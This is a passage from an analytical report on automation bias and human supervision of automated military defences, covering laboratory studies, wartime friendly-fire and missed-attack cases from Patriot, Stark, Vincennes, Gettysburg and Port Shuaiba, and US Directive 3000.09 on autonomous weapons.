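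Studies of driving offer evidence about people who supervise a machine during long uneventful periods. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorates compared with manual driving if they do other tasks while the automation is on. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) described earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, and studies disagreed about whether their mental workload changed. Unlike a driver, who can choose to keep watching the road, a pilot always has other tasks, such as navigating, flying and talking on the radio, so the review's finding about drivers doing other tasks is the relevant one.

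Jamieson and Skraaning object on more fundamental grounds. They doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather study particular cases and draw design principles from them. Their objection is strong against using the students' 65% as an estimate for a warship. It is weaker against the more modest claim that people check a usually reliable machine less than they should, because studies have found this among students and pilots, and with several kinds of aid.

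Self-protection crews may also trust their equipment too little. The aids in these experiments were usually right, whereas a crew whose missile warner gives mostly false alarms is more likely to ignore a real warning than to believe a false one. Complacency is a greater danger with equipment that seldom gives an alarm, such as a ship's last-ditch gun in peacetime.

### Instructions, practice and displays

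Skitka tried the obvious remedy, telling people to check, in a second experiment with 144 students. The aid again made six omissions and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. A third group received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

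The on-screen reminder had no measurable effect. Students told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 wrong instructions, and those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable difference. The explanation reduced the average to 2.59. That is a useful improvement for a few minutes of teaching, but students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because a person who receives a wrong instruction at least has a chance to check it, but gets no signal to check when the automation misses a threat. To catch missed threats, a crew would need to look at the raw picture at regular intervals, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

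Experiencing an aid's failures seems to make people check it more than instructions do. In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced the aid failing checked it less. In their own second experiment, failures affected participants more strongly than a run of correct advice did. A squadron could include a few false alarms in simulator sessions, such as a friendly rocket that the warner reports as a missile.

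Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate of the real equipment, because operators would stop trusting it. Extra false alarms would do little except increase distrust in a crew whose warner already gives them every day. Bainbridge also points out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

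Displays that show how sure the system is could help for a different reason. A single alarm tone can hide large differences in the evidence. In the sensor model used earlier, missiles score 3 on average and harmless sources score 0. If 1 event in 1,000 is a missile, then about 1 in 28 of the events that score above 2 is a missile. Among events that score between 1 and 2, only 1 in 1,000 is, the same rate as for all events. If both bands trigger the same tone, the pilot cannot tell a warning that deserves attention from one that hardly does.

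It is less certain that pilots would use the extra information. Manzey and colleagues found signs that some participants looked at contradictory readings without taking them in, and pilots might do the same with a number beside an alarm. The 2014 meta-analysis found no link between the quality of the displays and how well people coped with failures, but it had too few studies to rule one out. A designer has better grounds for using two clearly different alarms than for adding a percentage that a pilot must read and interpret in three seconds.

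### A second crew member

In Skitka's second experiment, the 48 pairs did not do measurably better than the 48 people who worked alone, either on the 6 unannounced events or on the wrong instructions. Participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events on average, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss an event about 10% of the time, and a pair would miss about 0.6 of the 6.

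With that many crews, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement from 1.85 to 0.6, but it could have missed an improvement of half an event. So a second person may help a little, but the two people's monitoring was clearly far from independent. They had the same aid and the same screen, and each may have relied on the other. Skitka cites research in which people on a vigilance task made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

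The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A second crew member might do better if checking were their main job, or if they had different evidence. For example, a door gunner watching the ground can see evidence against a false missile warning that a second person reading the same display would miss. Skitka did not test either arrangement, but both address the probable reasons her pairs gained so little.

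### Automation that adjusts to workload

Adaptive automation gives the machine more work when the operator is overloaded and returns it when the workload falls, to avoid boredom as well as overload. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a naval version. The officer and the computer keep separate assessments of every track near the ship, so the computer's assessment is always available as a second opinion.

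Its four levels are "advice", "consent", "veto" and "system". At "advice", the officer can look up the computer's assessment. At "consent", the computer points out where its assessment differs from the officer's. Despite the name, it does not prepare a response and wait for approval. At "veto", the computer acts and alerts the officer, who can intervene. At "system", it takes over the task completely.

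The computer changes level either when time is running out on a particular track or when the officer seems overloaded. Time is running out if, for instance, a hostile missile has come within a set distance and nobody has engaged it. The computer estimates overload from the number of tracks, how many are hostile or hard to identify, how often the two assessments differ, and how slowly the officer reacts to those differences.

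In one test of these estimates, 18 students watched 9, 19 or 34 tracks and reported a higher workload each time the number rose. De Greef and Arciszewski distrust physiological measures, such as those in the British Cognitive Cockpit, because the body reacts with a delay and people can be under strain while still performing well. They also doubt that an overloaded operator would remember to ask for help. This is a fair objection to automation whose level only the operator can change, though a single prepared command, like the plays Miller and Parasuraman proposed, would be easier to remember than a menu.

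The researchers then compared adaptive and fixed automation with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes and involved either conventional air and sea warfare or a search for smugglers with a possible terrorist attack. Performance was clearly better with adaptive automation, while the officers' ratings of workload and trust did not change. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60% overall and 65% in the more ambiguous scenarios, with no negative side effects.

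This is better evidence than most for self-protection, because the participants were experienced naval personnel doing something close to their real job. But with only eight participants, a rare harmful side effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Greater efficiency also doesn't show that officers catch more of the machine's mistakes, since an officer who handles tracks faster may spend less time looking at each one.

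Automating routine identification gives the officer more time for the doubtful tracks. But if the machine takes over the decision to fire, it does so when the officer is least able to supervise it, and a response that the designers call "veto" may in practice be unattended. A navy could get most of the benefit by shifting the identification of easy tracks between officer and machine as workload changes, while keeping the authority to fire under rules that the crew has set beforehand.

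### Is poor supervision a reason for full automation?

If people miss so much, one could argue that they should not supervise at all. Skitka's figures seem to support this, since her students did hardly better with the aid than it would have done alone. The argument is right when there is too little time for a veto, because a nominal supervisor then only makes the arrangement look safer than it is.

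For slower and more harmful responses, making no response can be better than either acting automatically or asking an operator. In the earlier worked example with a false-alarm loss of 100, the operator wrongly approved 20% of false alarms, and asking was the best option, with a total loss of about 95,000. If the operator instead approves 65%, the rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, the loss from asking rises to about 140,000. Automatic action is then better, at about 120,000, and making no response is best, at 99,000.

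An operator who approves so readily would probably also approve more real alarms in time. But with 65% wrong approvals, the operator would have to approve about 82% of real alarms in time for asking to be better than not responding, compared with 30% in the original example. The students' rate does not transfer directly to a crew, but the calculation shows that a bad supervisor can be a reason to take a response off the automatic list, and a bad supervisor does not make the sensor more accurate or the response less harmful.

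With flares, whose false-alarm cost was 1, automatic release remains far better than asking, so poor supervision hardly matters.

Designers can therefore assess each threat condition as though nobody will stop the response, and automate the response only if it is still worthwhile. Bainbridge took a similar position on failures that develop within seconds. She thought they required a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

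Automating fewer conditions gives the crew more to do. If a ship's officers have to judge every track themselves, they will be overloaded in the kind of attack the automation is meant for. But the work also keeps them in practice and means they already know the situation when a hard case arises. The best responses to hand back to the crew are therefore those that are harmful when wrong, leave enough time for a decision, and come up often enough in exercises for people to stay good at them.

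A supervisor who misses the first mistake can still prevent the next one. If a ship's gun fires at a friendly drone, an officer may recognise the error from the result and switch off automatic engagement before a second drone arrives. A stop control is therefore worth keeping even on a response that passes the test without one, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent the first mistake.

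## What have wartime errors shown?

Crews at war have made mistakes like those of the laboratory students. Official inquiries have recorded what the crews saw on their screens and what they did next. In four of the six cases below, a crew or its system fired at friendly or civilian aircraft. In the other two, the defences never fired and an attack got through.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

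Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but its batteries could fire in self-defence at anti-radar missiles.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado as it started its descent towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both people on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched.

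Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radar missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards the battery met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The US Army later chose a similar remedy for its helicopters' missile warning system, shortening the list of threats.

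A valid encrypted reply would have prevented the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for a failed transponder, but they could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

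The battery could also have sent queries in an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. But if the transponder had lost power completely, the codes would probably not have saved this aircraft.

The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself.

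The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person took the last step, as in "prepare and ask", but it does not name the firing mode. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in this war as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. A crew trained this way may approve firing at almost anything the system classifies as a missile.

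Official sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. One figure may be the time until the supposed missile would arrive and the other the time left for a decision within the firing sequence, but this explanation appears in neither source. The difference matters because the British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule to wait 20 seconds would have been quite practical if the crew had a minute, but would have meant not firing if they had only 10 seconds.

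The crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the inquiry criticised the rules themselves. The rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence at anything the software classified as an anti-radar missile, so one wrong classification both identified a target and authorised firing at it. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### An order that launched a missile

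Later in the same campaign, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The fullest public account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, wrote it after leading the Army Research Laboratory's study of both shootdowns. He calls it a mostly personal story, so it lacks the authority of an official finding.

In his account, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher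 fired.

The commanders had used an arming switch as a form of human approval. This can work if everyone remembers that arming the launcher also releases the missile, but the tactical director either didn't know that or forgot it under pressure. Like arming the launcher, the Chinook's SEMI setting sounded more cautious than it was.

The missile then searched for its target with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but the F/A-18 was nearby. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

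According to his 2007 study and the Defense Science Board, however, Patriot classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The later account has more detail and explains why nobody recognised a fighter on the screen, but the inquiries that could confirm it are classified. If it is right, a better IFF system might not have helped, because there was no aircraft at the track's position to reply to a query.

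An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. By his account, this left Patriot unable to do its job, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, though Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

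### What the Patriot reviews recommended

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two against friendly aircraft were 18% of the total, a rate the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the missile engagements as confirmed successes and one as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

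The board considered the automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, in which there were nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. When real threats are rare, a few errors make up a large share of responses, as with missile warnings. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2% of engagements.

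The board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It called for an IFF repair, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of tracks between units, and a protocol with more operator oversight and control.

The Army Research Laboratory's two main recommendations were to re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, would make the final firing decisions, and to develop more expert crews. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but this information had not reached operator training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its own board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" instead of judgement.

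Neither recommendation works well alone. A soldier who has the final decision but no reason to doubt the screen will approve the computer's mistakes, and expertise helps little if the launcher fires before the expert can act. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) wanted crews to practise on surprising cases and learn that the system is usually right but sometimes wrong. They warn that complete distrust would also be a problem.

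The Army changed its software and training, but tests suggest that this was not enough. In a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The trial also included a new command post, where a larger team, rather than two people in a van, would make the firing decision. Its designers had to show both that the team understood the situation better and that it could decide quickly enough. Hawley noted that the crews had not been trained well, so it is hard to tell how much the equipment contributed to the errors.

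In 2017 he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in being proved right. He still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large missile attack, when operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed.

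### Two American ships in the Gulf

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The ship had a defence available, but it was not set to respond. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had tracked the aircraft and asked it by radio to identify itself, but Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf and the watch did not expect an attack.

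The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby, a setting in which it does not fire automatically, and the ship's crew did not fire chaff. The Exocet is a subsonic sea-skimming missile, so a radar that detected it at the horizon could have given roughly a minute and a half of warning, but the first clear warning came from a lookout who saw a missile seconds before it struck. The Navy's formal investigation, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, held the captain and his watch officers responsible for failing to use the ship's defences. The rules of engagement had allowed them to defend the ship.

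On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter approaching to attack.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But sailors told the captain that the aircraft was descending, and one had linked it to a military code. The captain had just under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The launch needed his authorisation, so the ship did not fire automatically.

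The investigators thought that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to misread the data. They did not recommend disciplining the captain. A better sensor would not have helped in this case, because the correct altitude was already on a screen a few metres away. Asking a second person to read the number aloud might have prevented the error.

Hawley and Mares summarise more than ten years of Navy research that followed. The Navy concluded that good decisions depend mainly on understanding the situation, which requires technical and tactical expertise that better displays cannot replace. It also found that Aegis crews needed practice with ambiguous situations and that ships should train whole teams as well as individuals.

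Together, the Stark and Vincennes cases show why nobody can choose a setting by looking only at the last disaster. A captain in the Gulf in 1988 knew that the Stark had waited and been hit. The Vincennes crew also waited for several minutes and questioned the doubtful contact by radio, but their fear of an attack affected how they interpreted it.

### The Gettysburg and the broken IFF

On the night of 21 December 2024 (GMT), the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornet fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew of two ejected. The other missed a second jet, passing one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's strike group along with drones.

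The US Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The Navy's own short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

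Several independent ways of recognising a friend failed on the same night. Seck reports that Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, was down for about three hours. The ship's IFF equipment had suffered repeated faults for weeks, and the air-defence plan had not reached every unit. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the two jets were labelled "unknown". TWZ adds that the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

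The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed and the new operators did not know IFF was not working. They could therefore misread an aircraft's failure to reply. Silence is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and when the interrogator is broken it is no evidence at all, because friendly and enemy aircraft are equally silent.

The accounts of the investigation report that the captain decided to fire, but none states which mode Aegis was in. Investigators found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy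 relieved the captain of his post the following month. It later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. By the time it released the investigation, it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

A person could still have stopped the engagement, but that safeguard also failed. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the group had taken for a missile. Then a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." According to Seck, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

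A hold-fire order after one minute would probably have come too late for both jets, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The remaining four minutes put other aircraft at risk, including a third Super Hornet that the cruiser had targeted but not fired at. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. For a hold-fire order to work, an officer must therefore feel entitled to give it on a suspicion, and must have a channel on which the firing crew will hear it.

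### The drone that nobody detected

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a logistics headquarters at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. The US Army's findings became public nine months later. In an Associated Press account published by The Times of Israel as *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, an American official says that a jet-powered Shahed drone evaded the defences.

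A person familiar with the findings told The Washington Post that no sensor picked up the drone and that it dived vertically onto the building, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). Survivors heard an unfamiliar sound seconds before it hit. The Associated Press then obtained the Army's report, which, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), confirms that radar did not detect the drone and that no alarm sounded.

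This was a missed threat, so changing the level of automation would have made no difference. An alarm might have saved lives even without an interceptor, because people could have taken cover. But that would have required a sensor that could detect a small object diving from above, or a lower detection threshold, which would have caused more false alarms.

It is less clear whether anyone should have prepared better. The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and recommended no discipline, but officers who served at the port told the Associated Press that their commanders knew it lacked defences against drones. The American official said the investigation was meant to establish facts rather than wrongdoing, so the absence of blame is weak evidence that nobody made a mistake. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes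 the report as nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, which leaves outsiders little chance to check its findings.

### What a different level would have changed

| Case | What the crew believed | What released the response | Time available | Official view of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radar missile | The crew, following the system's classification | About 1 minute, or under 10 seconds | Broad criteria, weak rules, training, IFF and communications |
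| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | The system, once a launcher was ready | Not stated | The director should have stopped it, according to the Army board |
| Stark, 1987 | No attack expected | No response | Seconds after the sighting | Officers failed to use the defences |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Attacking fighter | The captain | Under 4 minutes | Crew misread correct data under stress |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | The captain | Not stated | Wrong decision, poor training and faulty equipment |
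| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | No attack detected | No response | Seconds after the sound | No blame assigned |

The level of automation made the clearest difference in the F/A-18 case. If the batteries had been in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, moving the launchers to ready would not have fired anything. Someone would have had to approve the engagement separately, which would have given the tactical director the second look that commanders wanted. The director might still have approved it, since the false track looked like a ballistic missile, but nobody would have launched by accident.

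Requiring human approval would probably have changed little in the Tornado case, because the battery's crew apparently approved the launch. A short compulsory wait would have been more useful, if the British figure of one minute is right. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, because it is aimed at the crew. The crew might also have switched off the radar for a while, so that an anti-radar missile had no signal to follow, but they would then have been unable to see any incoming ballistic missiles.

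More automation might have saved the Stark, because a Phalanx in automatic mode can fire even if the watch officer does not expect an attack. But the gun stood near the stern, and the superstructure may have blocked its view of the missiles, so the crew might have had to turn the ship as well as switch modes. Leaving the gun in automatic mode for weeks would also have put the many friendly and neutral aircraft nearby at risk, though the speed and path limits described earlier reduce that risk. Automatic mode therefore looks like the better setting for the minutes when an armed aircraft was approaching, even if not for the whole patrol.

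The Vincennes shootdown suggests that human approval is not always the safer choice. An automatic mode limited by an Aegis doctrine statement to low, fast missiles would not have fired on a climbing airliner. The captain could fire because he had authority over contacts that no such statement covered. However, a broader statement that treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran as hostile would have led to the same result faster.

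The Navy has not released the details needed to tell whether full automation would have changed the outcome for the Gettysburg. The crew had mistaken jets on a landing approach for missiles. If the jets' tracks also met the system's criteria for missiles, automatic mode would have fired too, perhaps at the third jet as well. If the crew misread tracks that the criteria would have excluded, automatic mode would have held fire. "Notify only" would not have prevented the mistake, because the captain would still have received the same wrong information. Telling the new watch that IFF was broken would have taken almost no effort and could have prevented the shooting at every level of automation.

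A person approved the shots at the airliner and the Super Hornets, and apparently the shot at the Tornado. The same may be true of the three F-15Es that an ally shot down over Kuwait in 2026. Hawley concludes from Patriot that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. That seems right for the Tornado, where the Patriot crew accepted the computer's classification, but it doesn't fit the Vincennes well, because the crew there acted on their own mistake instead of the correct data.

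### Why these cases cannot give error rates

The 18% error rate for Patriot is an actual count, 2 errors in only 11 engagements. Even if the engagements had been independent trials under constant conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not independent, because commanders put the launchers on standby in response to the first error, and that change created the conditions for the second.

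The error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. Two shootdowns are 18% of engagements but about 0.005% of coalition flights, many of which never came near a Patriot. The Defense Science Board points out that some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation even smaller. A pilot cares most about the risk per flight, while an officer about to approve a launch needs to know what share of such launches are wrong.

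The other cases lack even basic counts. Seck reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a friendly aircraft. An error rate can't be calculated from that figure, because it would require the number of times crews had to judge whether a friendly aircraft was a threat, which nobody has published.

Inquiries also follow disasters, so they don't show how often a mode makes mistakes. Suppose that one mode makes 2 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, another makes 2 in 100, and every mistake is investigated. A reader who knew only about the investigations would think the two modes equally dangerous. The safer mode may even produce more famous accidents if crews use it far more often. The six cases here are an even more selective sample, because they are well known and governments released information about them.

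Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. Nothing went visibly wrong, so the Army became more confident in the system. A crew that refuses a wrong recommendation leaves even less of a record, although measuring the value of human approval would require a count of those refusals.

The official findings are also a biased sample of causes. The British inquiry into the Tornado looked mainly at criteria, rules and equipment, while the American investigation of the Gettysburg put most of the blame on one captain. Yet both incidents involved a faulty IFF system, a crew with a poor picture of the airspace, and a decision that looked obvious to the crew at the time. A count of "human error" and "equipment failure" in the two reports would therefore partly reflect the investigators' habits.

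To compare levels of automation, an armed force would need to record every track that met a threat condition, including those it did not fire at. Each record would need to include the system's mode and advice, the person's decision and what the object turned out to be. Modern combat systems already log much of this. Investigators used the Vincennes' recordings to establish that the airliner had been climbing, and similar recordings from uneventful days would show how often crews correctly leave an airliner alone.

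## What do the rules on autonomous weapons allow?

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the department designs, tests, approves and uses weapons that can select targets. American crews of Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and tanks with Trophy work under it. The directive is an internal policy that the department can rewrite or waive, and it does not bind allied forces.

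The department issued the first version in 2012 and the current one in January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Washington Post found no new version by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, and none seems to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore still appears to be in force, though it could be replaced at any time.

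### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank threats and time the shot. "Prepare and ask" counts as semi-autonomous because the operator's approval is treated as selecting the target. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision, so a pilot who approves every request by reflex has still formally selected the target.

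An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon, which corresponds to "act unless stopped", is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a target that an operator has selected, but a general class or type of target does not. An Aegis doctrine statement about low, fast tracks describes a class, so a ship that fires automatically under it is using an autonomous weapon, however carefully the crew wrote the conditions in advance. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also counts as autonomous, even if its crew always keeps it in semi-automatic mode.

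Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, and proposes tightening the definitions in the coming update.

### Appropriate human judgement

The directive requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. A contributor to War on the Rocks adds that it does not prohibit any particular type of autonomous weapon.

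Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one they have. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official may have meant only AI tools that help choose targets for attack. If firing a ship's gun at an incoming missile counts as a critical decision, the statement is wrong about American weapons in general, because some ships' guns can do this automatically.

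The directive is more concrete about controls, requiring the operator's display and switches to make clear which actions the person must perform and which the system will perform. The Chinook's SEMI switch position, which releases countermeasures without the operator's approval, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, if the directive applies to flare dispensers at all.

### The exception for local defence

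An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

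The exception removes both rounds of review for operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defence can easily handle. The supervised weapon must defend an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, and it does not require the attack to be time-critical.

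Even when a weapon is exempt from senior review, lawyers must review it, engineers must test it, and the service must train its operators. Somebody must also document why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. A commander who wants to use it outside the exempt purposes needs specific senior approval first. For weapons that do need senior review, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

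The Department of Defense widened the exception in 2023. The earlier version covered only the static defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms, and it ruled out "selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version replaces that phrase with "materiel targets" and allows networked defence, in which the launcher can be in a different place from what it protects. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added procedures and clarifications but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

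### Four responses under the directive

| Response, if automatic | Likely treatment | Senior approvals | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flares | Outside the directive | None | Whether a flare dispenser is part of a weapon system |
| Jamming | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | None | Little |
| Vehicle interceptor | Exempt as supervised local defence | None, if it counts as supervised | Whether anyone supervises an interception that nobody can stop |
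| Ship's missile fired at an aircraft | Exempt in some situations | Two rounds, if outside the exception | Whether a crewed aircraft is a materiel target and its approach a time-critical attack |

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. An ordinary flare is unguided and destroys nothing, so the most natural reading is that the directive does not cover it. If a flare did count as applying force to the missile, it would fall under a separate exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. On either reading, no senior official has to approve automatic flares. But if the directive does not cover flares, its requirement for clear controls does not cover the Chinook's switch.

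Jamming is the easiest case because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require an operator to supervise it, and the earlier version named "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of such force. A jammer may therefore act unattended. The exemption depends only on the kind of force and the kind of target, so it covers a jammer that jams an ally's radar as well as one that jams an incoming missile. Preventing the jamming of allies is left to the rules of engagement and to whoever writes the rule set.

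An active protection system meets most of the conditions for local defence. Its target, a rocket-propelled grenade, is equipment, the attack is extremely time-critical, and there are people in the vehicle. It may not meet the supervision condition, because the crew can switch the system off but cannot veto an individual interception. If supervision means being able to end each engagement, the interceptor is an unsupervised weapon and needs both rounds of approval. The off switch may be enough if supervision only means being able to stop the system before the damage becomes unacceptable.

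The looser reading is probably intended, since an exception for time-critical attacks would have little use if it covered only those slow enough for a person to veto. The 2026 memorandum supports this reading by defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which a crew can do after the event. Outsiders cannot check how the department classifies any of these systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still disclosing little.

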